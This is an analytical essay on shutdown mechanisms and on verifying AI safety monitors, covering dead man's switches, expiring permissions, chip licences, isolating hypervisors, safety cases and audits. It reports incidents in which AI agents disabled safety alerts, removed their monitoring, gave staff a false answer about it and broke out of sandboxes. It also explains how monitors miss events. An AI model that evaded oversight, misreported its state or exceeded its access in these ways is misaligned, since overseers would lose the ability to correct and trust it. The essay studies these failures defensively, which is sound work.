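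Neither case affected anyone outside the company. IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. The Lithuanian news report *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, from tv3.lt, says OpenAI also recorded several cases of agents starting software with the monitoring switched off.

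The explanation matters for predicting what the agents will do next. An agent that took "no messages" too literally may need only clearer instructions, while one that tends to avoid observation may look for another way when someone blocks the first. In either case, the trigger doesn't fire, because a disconnected monitor raises no alarm. Letting agents edit the monitoring at all was a mistake, and OpenAI says it is making such edits harder. Staff also need a way to check that the monitoring is connected without asking the agent, since the Astra agent gave a false answer.

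## Shutdown that does not wait for a danger signal

A disconnected monitor raises no alarm, so a safeguard triggered only by alarms lets the system keep running. Engineers can reverse that default by making the system stop unless it keeps receiving a signal that conditions are safe.

Four designs rely less on an alarm. A dead man's switch stops the system when a regular confirmation fails to arrive. Permission that expires ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. Isolation that is always on works like a sandbox that blocks by default, and physical disconnection removes the cable or the power supply. Each still leaves something to check, and each has a price:

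| Design | What someone still has to detect or verify | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dead man's switch | that the confirmation comes from a working overseer, and that the switch itself works | a stop whenever the connection fails |
| Permission that expires | that the work should continue, at every renewal | interruptions and reviewers' time |
| Isolation that is always on | that the barrier has no gaps, and that whatever passes through it is harmless | tools and information the system cannot use |
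| Physical disconnection | that no other route exists and, if someone has to pull the plug, that there is reason to | all outside work, and a slow restart |

### Dead man's switches

A train driver keeps a pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if the pressure stops. The usual equivalent in computing is a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, each agent declares its own interval. If 2.5 intervals pass without a message, or two and a half minutes for an agent that sends one every minute, the server marks the agent as unreachable and notifies whoever is observing it.

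Operators would do better to set the heartbeat interval themselves, since an agent that declared a daily heartbeat could be silent for two and a half days before anyone was alerted. A heartbeat is also weak evidence that an agent is working properly, because any message from the agent counts as one. The protocol deals separately with agents that keep reporting while they are stuck or compromised.

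A heartbeat sent by the agent can reveal that the agent has crashed, which is rarely the danger people worry about. If the monitor sends the heartbeat instead, the agent loses its permission to run when the monitor goes quiet. That would probably have stopped the OpenAI agent that removed its monitoring system on 6 October, provided that the agent could not send the heartbeat itself. It might not have worked in the case three days earlier, when the agent turned off alerts to the security team, because the monitor might have kept sending heartbeats while its warnings reached nobody. To catch this, the heartbeat has to travel the same route as a real alert.

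A switch that trips when heartbeats from the monitor go missing can stop the agent needlessly if the network loses messages. Suppose the monitor sends one heartbeat a minute and the network loses 1% of them at random. A switch that trips on a single missing heartbeat would stop the agent about 14 times a day. Waiting for two missing heartbeats in a row would cut that to about once a week, but would delay every stop by another minute. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

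### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig's well blew out even though the rig had a dead man's switch on the seabed. *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014), the US Chemical Safety Board's official account of the equipment failure, explains why. The rig's blowout preventer, a stack of sealing devices on top of the well, included a blind shear ram with blades that could cut through the drillpipe and then close off the well. Once the crew had armed it, the dead man's system would close this ram if three things happened together: the rig's power and communications failed, the two control pods on the stack lost contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure from the rig disappeared. Either pod could close the ram on its own.

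On 20 April 2010, oil and gas began flowing into the well at about 8:51 p.m., according to the investigators' simulation. The dead man's system acted only when power, communications and hydraulics were all lost. All three kept working for about 58 minutes while the well was getting out of control. The first explosions, at about 9:49, probably cut the lines and met the system's conditions.

Both pods turned out to have wiring faults. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires had falsely indicated a loss of power and communications, so the pod had been running on its battery while monitoring for a drop in hydraulic pressure. The battery went flat before the day of the accident.

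In the yellow pod, a valve that had to open had two coils so that one could open it if the other failed, but someone had wired them to oppose each other. With both coils energised, the valve would most likely have stayed shut. CSB concluded that it opened, allowing the backup system to operate, because another battery had failed and left only one coil working.

The shear ram still did not seal the well. The drillpipe had buckled off-centre, so the ram closed only partly and punctured the pipe. The crew had stopped the flow with a different ram a few minutes earlier, and the puncture restarted it. Investigators consider this the most likely sequence but could not rule out every other account. Some of the doubt is about whether the shear ram closed that evening or only two days later, when underwater vehicles triggered a separate emergency function.

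At the time, neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test the dead man's system. A simple proof test might not have been enough. In examinations after the accident, the yellow pod completed the whole sequence three times, although the first closure was delayed, apparently until the weak battery ran out. A tester who saw the ram close would have passed the pod, even though it depended on a flat battery and routine battery replacement would probably have disabled it. Testers would have had to check each coil alone and then both together.

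The fail-safe default of OpenAI's Control Room also needs testing. Someone has to occasionally take the service down on purpose and confirm that every engine stops.

### Permission that expires

Expiring permissions need only occasional confirmation, whereas a dead man's switch needs a constant stream. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an agent a small set of standing permissions and grants any others as temporary leases. With the paper's example settings, a lease to read lasts at most 60 minutes and a lease to write at most 20. The agent can return a permission early, which saves some of its limited budget. Otherwise the issuer withdraws it when the lease runs out, and withdraws all the extra permissions if the budget reaches zero, in both cases without needing the agent's cooperation.

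*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found mechanisms for granting and checking an agent's permissions but almost none for revoking them as circumstances change or letting them expire over time. Agents also pass credentials to the sub-agents they start, and these credentials have to stop working too. Under the legal scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking one credential therefore invalidates every credential derived from it.

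Expiry limits how long a forgotten permission stays dangerous, but someone still has to judge each renewal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission can outlast its task or run out halfway through. An eight-hour job that needs to write throughout would use 24 leases of 20 minutes each. If a person took five minutes to approve each lease, the agent would wait for two hours, and the person would probably stop reading the requests well before the end. Too many requests lead people to grant broad approvals that never expire.

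Automating the renewals removes the wait, but someone must then decide what the program checks. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines agents that earn more authority, up to a fixed ceiling, by producing evidence of good work. According to the paper, the evidence requirement fails as a security control whenever the agent can fabricate the evidence, so the protection has to come from the ceiling set by the user.

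### Chips that run only with a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, proposes putting a security module in every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless the chip has up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence. Licences would expire, and the manufacturer or a regulator would renew them periodically.

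The argument is mainly about export controls, which governments struggle to enforce once chips have left the country. Smugglers already traffic AI chips. If a chip needs a licence to run, it can still be controlled abroad, because the issuer can decline to renew the licence if the owner obtained the chip illegally or refuses a legally required check. CNAS also argues that the idea is feasible because much of the technology already exists. Apple, for example, uses comparable mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones.

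CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these mechanisms aren't built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. Governments would also have to track who owns the chips, inspect them where necessary, and agree on the scheme with the few countries in the supply chain. More than a year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

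To make tampering harder, Petrie (2025) proposes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that thousands of small circuits be spread across the chip, each controlling some essential operation. A circuit produces a random number, and the authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse a licence. The licence adds to an allowance, each operation subtracts one, and the circuit stops when the allowance reaches zero. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

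Petrie chose a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. This reason is convincing, but it applies far more to stolen chips than to an AI company's own data centre, where staff can turn off the power.

The design shifts trust to whoever holds the signing keys. A thief who copied them could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to act together to sign. Licences should last for days so that the chips keep working through a network failure.

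Those days are a problem if the aim is to stop a dangerous AI system. Suppose a licence covers three days of computing at full speed, and the authority learns of the danger just after issuing one. The chip can run for three more days, or six at half speed, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. By comparison, Control Room's limit is 35 seconds. The authority also has to learn of the danger, and Petrie's paper does not cover how it decides.

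### Guillotine

A developer that does not want to wait for a licence to run out can restrict what the model can access from the start. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, designed a hypervisor for this purpose. A hypervisor is software that runs other programs in isolation and controls their access to the hardware. They argue that the computer a large model runs on has to contain it, because nobody can yet read the model's intentions and training may fail to make it safe. They assume the attacker is a model that studies its own sandbox to find a way out, a threat that earlier hypervisors did not face.

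Much of the protection is always on. The model runs on its own processor cores, which have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. It can't reach a network card or a disk directly. It has to leave a request in shared memory, and the hypervisor examines the request and carries it out if it is reasonable. The model also can't create new executable code while it runs.

The system has six levels of isolation. At the first, "standard", the model runs under the restrictions just described. "Probation" limits its inputs and outputs or adds logging. "Severed" closes all its channels but leaves it powered on so that people can examine it. "Offline" cuts the power and physically disconnects the cables, and "decapitation" damages the cables so that someone has to replace them. The last level, "immolation", destroys the hardware, for instance by fire or flooding.

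Guillotine also has a dead man's switch. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either side misses one. These heartbeats show whether the hypervisor and the console are in contact, but not whether the model is behaving.

For that, Guillotine needs a misbehaviour detector, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box. They list techniques it might use, such as screening the model's outputs, and say the best choice depends on the model. They also place the detector in the trusted computing base, the parts that must work for the system to be secure. Disconnection and destruction therefore depend either on lost contact or on the kind of monitor whose reliability nobody has established. The most drastic levels need the most reliable trigger, because a false alarm that led to immolation would destroy a data centre.

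Seven human administrators can also change the isolation level. Five must agree to relax it, but three can tighten it. This makes it difficult for a model to get out by persuasion, because it would have to convince five people. Three administrators can also order a shutdown, and any three can block the restart by refusing to approve it.

Mickens and colleagues admit that the system would cost model owners more to run, and that proving the hypervisor's software correct is laborious. Inspectors would have to check the hardware and destruction mechanisms in person, and make sure a model has not persuaded a technician to install something new. Laws would have to require developers to use the system. They also concede that the kind of AI whose harms they discuss did not exist when they wrote. They report no prototype, so nobody knows how much the isolation would slow a model down.

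NVIDIA says that its Sentry design, described in *Law at the Speed of AI*, monitors agents from a separate trust domain and can quarantine one within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. That would be fast enough for harms that take seconds, but Sentry still depends on a danger signal because something has to recognise the attempt.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that a sandbox that lets nothing in or out is useless, except as an experiment to see whether the AI escapes. Reading the AI's work only after switching it off doesn't entirely solve this, because the AI could write it to persuade people to switch the AI on again with fewer restrictions. The paper takes the opposite approach to the problem.

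### An AI with the goal of shutting down

Most goals give a capable AI a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish its work afterwards. By the time people notice that it has become dangerously capable, it may be able to prevent the shutdown. Conitzer, building on earlier work by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson among others, proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. An AI too weak to reach the off switch would then do the work, and one strong enough to be dangerous would switch itself off.

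The AI sits inside an inner and an outer sandbox. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it, and a simple, quick off switch sits just outside. The outer one is as strong as the developer can make it. If the worry is unrestricted internet access, the developer can set up a public web page and shut the AI down as soon as it visits. If the worry is manipulation, the way out could be a set of puzzles about what people are thinking, which must be easier than manipulating a real person.

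Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which the developer would never create a dangerous AI:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to leave the inner sandbox. This fails if the developer overlooks a dangerous ability.
- The developer finishes testing an AI between those two levels before trying a more powerful one. A sudden jump in ability would skip this step.
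- The AI that can leave does so at once and presses the button. Training may have taught it a different goal from the intended one, or it may finish its other tasks first and make large changes in the world while doing so.
- The developer then stops building stronger AI. People may instead strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on.

The proof takes one step. Anyone who built a dangerous AI would first have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and would have stopped there.

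Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong, and the last looks especially weak after 2026. OpenAI responded to its agents' escapes by closing the gaps and resuming training. That is sensible for an ordinary sandbox, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety valve. The third assumption is also hard to meet with models that already misjudge which instruction takes priority, as in the speedrun.

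Conitzer discusses further objections in the paper. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first launch other AIs to make sure that it stays off. It might waste time looking for a way to shut itself down. People could also come to depend on a system that works for years and then shuts itself down. Conitzer claims only that a developer could add the method to others, not that it is sufficient.

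An agent that readily shuts down can also obey the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

Conitzer accurately describes the inner sandbox as a kind of tripwire. It replaces a monitor that watches for bad behaviour with a test of ability that the AI has a reason to pass. The developer still needs trigger assurance, because they have to show that the test detects every dangerous ability early enough. The valve also does not stop an AI from causing harm with ordinary abilities, such as by deleting the wrong files.

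### Harm while every confirmation arrives

If a system stops by default, it might seem that nobody needs to prove that a danger signal will come. That is true when the danger is lost contact, because the missing message is itself the signal. The incidents of 2026 were mostly of another kind:

| Incident | Would a dead man's switch or expiring permission have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Probably not. The agents were running normally, and staff had themselves restarted the evaluations on 7 July. |
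| Training run that contacted an outside chatbot, September | Not before the contact. If a person had had to renew the run every 30 minutes, it might have ended about two hours sooner. |
| Agent that removed its monitoring system, October | Probably, if the run had needed a heartbeat from the monitor. |

Requiring OpenAI's staff to renew the evaluation would have made no difference in July, because they believed it should continue. A licence on the chips would not have helped either, since the agents were running on computers that OpenAI was entitled to use. Only a barrier that blocked the agents' route out, or a warning that someone acted on, could have helped.

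Slow deterioration is even less likely to interrupt a heartbeat. *The Law of Stop* describes agents that commit a violation through a series of small, apparently sensible steps, none of which clearly signals danger. In one study it cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. A monitor can therefore help with this kind of harm in a way that a timer, which only limits how long the harm continues, cannot.

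A developer can combine the two by making the monitor's approval the confirmation, so that the agent continues only while the monitor keeps reporting that it has checked and found nothing wrong. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of dangerous events when it is working but is down 5% of the time. If the agent keeps running during outages, the monitor catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of all dangerous events. Stopping the agent during outages also prevents the events that would have happened then, which raises the share prevented to 90.5%. The agent loses about 36 hours of work a month, which gives staff a strong reason to repair the monitor. The other 9.5% of events get through under either design because the monitor examines and approves them.

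## Who verifies the monitor

When a monitor approves a dangerous event, it leaves no sign of its mistake, so someone has to look for such mistakes. In AI, the company that built the monitor usually does this. Anthropic's 40-attack test and OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, each tested the company's own monitoring. Functional-safety standards don't leave this checking to the builder alone.

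### The distance between builder and assessor

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone who did not do the work judges whether the protective function is safe enough. The standard distinguishes three degrees of independence. An independent person took no part in the work and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation also has its own management and resources. The minimum rises with the safety integrity level:

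| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | a person |
| SIL 2 | a person, or a department if the design is unfamiliar or complex |
| SIL 3 | a department, or an organisation if the design is unfamiliar or complex |
| SIL 4 | an organisation |

An AI monitor is both unfamiliar and complex, so it would need the more distant assessor at SIL 2 and SIL 3.

Read literally, the table currently requires little of AI companies, because a colleague from another team could assess a monitor that aims only at SIL 1. But the required level depends on how much harm would result if the monitor missed a demand. An agent that can break into other companies' systems probably calls for more than SIL 1, in which case an assessment by a colleague would not be enough.

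The standard also requires engineers to analyse what a change to a protective function could affect before they make it. They then go back to the earliest stage of the work that the change affects and repeat the checks from there.

### When the model changes every few weeks

AI developers change both the agent and the monitor often. Suppose a company replaces its main agent every six weeks and alters its monitor every four, which is about 22 changes a year. If each change required a three-week review, the length of METR's reviews of company monitors so far, reviewing that one company would take 66 weeks a year.

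An outside review of a monitor can be out of date by the time it is published. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. When their public summary came out on 22 October, the version they had assessed was at least three months old. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

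Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing areas such as governance, do extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and leave the fastest-changing areas to continuous automated checks.

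For a monitor, the automated check could be a set of staged attacks run after every change. The monitor would regain credit only if its detection rate had not dropped. An outside organisation should keep the attacks secret, because a developer that tunes its monitor on them will get a good score that may not carry over to other attacks. A new agent would need a fuller review.

IEC 61508 also allows engineers to do only a small check after a small change, provided they have correctly worked out what the change affects. Those effects are much harder to work out for a language model than for a valve, because adding a few words to a monitor's instructions may change its verdicts on cases nobody had in mind.

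### A safety case for a trigger

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) applied it to advanced AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

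The part of the case that supports a trigger should begin with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For instance: when an agent in one of the company's research runs starts an unauthorised attempt to reach outside systems, the monitored shutdown will halt it within 60 minutes on at least 90% of occasions. The developer then needs evidence for each part of the trigger chain. The figures here are invented:

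| Part | Evidence | Supposed result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | a daily comparison of all running jobs with the jobs that send data to the monitor | 99% of dangerous events happen in monitored jobs |
| Coverage and delay | staged attacks by people who did not build the monitor, timed from the first outside action | 95% flagged within 25 minutes |
| Decision | unannounced drills at all hours, with alerts as vague as real ones | 97% lead to a stop order within 30 minutes |
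| Shutdown | stop orders on live jobs, confirmed by counting the requests the inference engines still serve | 99.5% halted within 5 minutes |

Multiplied together, the four results give about 0.91, so the claim holds, but only just.

Testing the parts separately takes a lot of work. To support each of the last three figures with 95% confidence, testers would need 59 staged attacks, 99 drills and 598 stops, all without a failure. Because each claim could still be wrong, the guaranteed confidence that all three are right is only 85%. By contrast, 29 tests of the whole chain without a failure would support the 90% claim directly, with 95% confidence. Testers would have to place the staged events in jobs picked at random from everything running, including jobs that nobody has connected to the monitor. Separate tests are still useful for finding which part is weak.

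The case should also list the doubts that remain:

- Real events may be harder to spot than the staged ones.
- Dangerous events may be concentrated in the unmonitored jobs, as with OpenAI's hacking evaluation in July.
- An agent may learn to act within the 25 minutes that the monitor needs.
- The next agent may fail in ways that the current one does not.

Each doubt needs someone to track it and a condition that would invalidate the case, such as a new model or a single unexplained miss. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* provides a good question for a reviewer: could the developer's internal agents cause serious harm without anyone catching them?

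### OpenAI's "north star" and its critics

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes a September 2026 post in which OpenAI described how it wants to document the safety of frontier training runs. Ideally, the documentation would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It added that cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity. In the quoted passage, OpenAI does not make a safety case a condition for continuing a training run.

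The outline covers the model's training environments, grading, containment, monitoring and alignment tests. It also includes written dissents, the ability to pause or roll back a run, and incident investigations. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist have to approve.

By 18 November, OpenAI had said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage, for example from research to internal use. On 1 December, its leaders went further and proposed that every developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first threshold would prioritise monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. Of these statements, this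 one comes closest to requiring evidence for a trigger, but it is a proposal to the industry and includes no date or number.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. They are criticising earlier research papers, not OpenAI's post. Their main complaint is that these papers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing bad enough to prevent it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument for its safety. A safety case should start with the design and continue until the system is retired.

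Feakins and colleagues also want the safety case to rest on risk management, in which engineers identify hazards, assess and control them, and state what level of risk is acceptable. Without this, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company was going to do anyway. The Buncefield safety report's claim about the leaking bunds was an example of paper safety.

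OpenAI's outline does better on the first complaint than the papers they examined, because it covers training and continues through incidents. It does less well on the second, because the parts thezvi quotes list safeguards and procedures without starting from a particular accident and working out what would have to stop it. In the same post, thezvi praises the list but worries about this reliance on listing. He doubts that completing every item would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

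He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. That would considerably strengthen the case for a trigger, because every blocked attempt also tests whether the monitor detects real misconduct. If the sandbox blocked 40 attempts in a month and the monitor flagged 25 of them, the developer would know that the monitor had missed 15 real attempts, which staged attacks could not have shown.

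All three approvers that thezvi lists are senior people at OpenAI. Under IEC 61508, the Head of Safety might count as an independent department if someone else runs the monitoring, but could not count as an independent organisation.

Some people reject safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, has argued that they have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. His worry is reasonable, since somebody who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons to say so. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is itself a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. An independent reviewer would also help, because the reviewer has no stake in the argument succeeding.

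### Outside checks so far

In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems as a test and had found several new weaknesses. The pilot review at OpenAI, which took about six person-weeks, also found several, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. Both reviews were short, so a longer one would probably find more.

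The terms of the OpenAI pilot limited what the public could learn from it. The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and CNA reports that they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. Outsiders therefore know that the monitor had serious gaps in July, but not how much to trust it now.

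In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a system with three tiers. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has the top tier's employee-like access.

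OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms. The two companies' arrangements compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | six METR staff | four organisations, including a team of six from Apollo for four months and a six-week assessment by Transluce |
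| Internal access | tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | agreed separately for each assessment, without the internal Slack |
| Talking to employees | as with a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | at Apollo and Transluce, staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | no veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

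Critics said OpenAI had not kept its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, calls the assessors' access very narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and chooses the staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms include these restrictions. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

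The limit on conversations matters a lot for a trigger because the trigger chain includes people. In May 2026, one team at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board, but the people who later led the response did not. An assessor limited to a list of approved names could easily have spoken only to those leaders.

The assessments also leave much of the trigger chain unchecked. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine safeguards, which is evidence on the monitors' coverage. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. But OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on the scope of a broader assessment of the monitors themselves. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.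 This is a large omission given the slow stop in September.

Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR has no such powers at Anthropic or OpenAI. It has also reviewed the monitors of both companies, so if its methods have a blind spot, the evidence from both companies will have the same one.

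Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. They regard the first as the highest that current practice reaches. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because it gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and they want a body to oversee the auditors. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more auditing, although that doesn't affect whether the argument for independence is sound.

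Some companies now do more than their written policies commit them to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues conclude that mechanisms for independent oversight are largely absent.

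Every developer scored below 25% for stating how much risk it will accept. Without that figure, nobody can work out how low a trigger's probability of failure on demand (PFD) must be. The ratings cover companies' documents rather than their practice, and companies have changed a good deal since 2025. Scores are also low partly because AI risk management is much newer than aviation risk management. Still, a company that adopted the best practice from each of its competitors would have scored 54%, so most could have scored higher by using existing practices.

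### What the law requires

A law could require a way to stop an AI system, a trigger that works, or evidence that the trigger works. Most current rules deal with only part of this:

| Rule | Stop mechanism | Working trigger | Evidence for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | yes, for high-risk systems | partly: people must be able to detect anomalies | no specific test or detection rate |
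| EU general-purpose AI code | no specific mechanism | no specific trigger | indirectly, through reports on safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | no | no | only what the developer's own framework promises |
| Illinois's SB 315 | no general standard for shutdown | no general standard for monitors | possibly, through audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | no specific mechanism | no specific trigger | possibly, through voluntary outside assessments |

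Article 14 is the only one that explicitly requires a way to stop the system. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Those people must also be able to monitor the system and notice abnormal behavior, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The article does not specify how often or how quickly they must notice it.

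Article 14 also applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, for example in hiring or credit scoring. The Act excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so an internal hacking evaluation like the one in July would fall outside Article 14. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance, which is less independence than IEC 61508 requires at SIL 1.

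The general-purpose AI code covers the most capable models, for which the Act has separate rules. Signing the code is one way to show compliance. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signatories must also assess risks including loss of control, explain why their safeguards are adequate and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. A regulator could use these requirements to ask for a monitor's detection rate and delay, but the code sets no standard for either.

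California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly covers some internal uses of its models. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, such as a model deceiving the developer to undermine monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The state may therefore learn that a monitor has failed, but developers do not have to show beforehand that the monitor works.

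Illinois adds audits from 2028. If the auditors compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the value of the audit will depend on how specific that framework is. For example, an auditor can test a promise to flag 95% of staged attacks within 25 minutes much more easily than one to provide "appropriate monitoring".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. A monitor is such a control, so the accord could lead to evidence on whether a containment trigger works, but a company could choose narrower assessments without breaking the law.

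Courts may be the first to require outside verification of safeguards. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it has guardrails approved by a third party, according to thezvi. Such an order would apply to only one company, and only after the incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. It could set a required detection rate and a maximum delay for monitored shutdowns, which no current rule does.

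### The case for imperfect monitors

Developers have a good argument for using monitors that nobody has proved reliable. Their agents are already at work, and a monitor that catches half of the dangerous events is better than none. Waiting for the kind of evidence required for nuclear plants would leave the agents unwatched, and much of that evidence can come only from running the monitor on real work. OpenAI also points to its other layers of protection.

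Demanding proof might also discourage openness. Anthropic drew criticism by publishing the attacks its monitor missed, while a company that published nothing would have had no poor score to explain. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring the same measurements from every company.

A developer should switch the monitor on but be careful about what else it lets the agent do as a result. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks would go dangerously wrong. Without a monitor, the developer would allow 1,000 tasks a month, and ten would go wrong. With a monitor that it believes catches 90% of dangerous events, it allows 5,000 tasks, of which 50 go wrong, and it expects five to get through. If the monitor catches only 50%, 25 get through, two and a half times as many as without a monitor. In this example, the monitor has to catch at least 80% to avoid making things worse.

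In September, OpenAI wrote that it would slow or stop systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard". A company can make that promise testable by stating in advance what detection rate and delay it considers sufficient, and by letting an outside assessor measure both. Until then, it can run the monitor on everything but limit each agent's access as if the monitor caught only as much as outsiders have confirmed.
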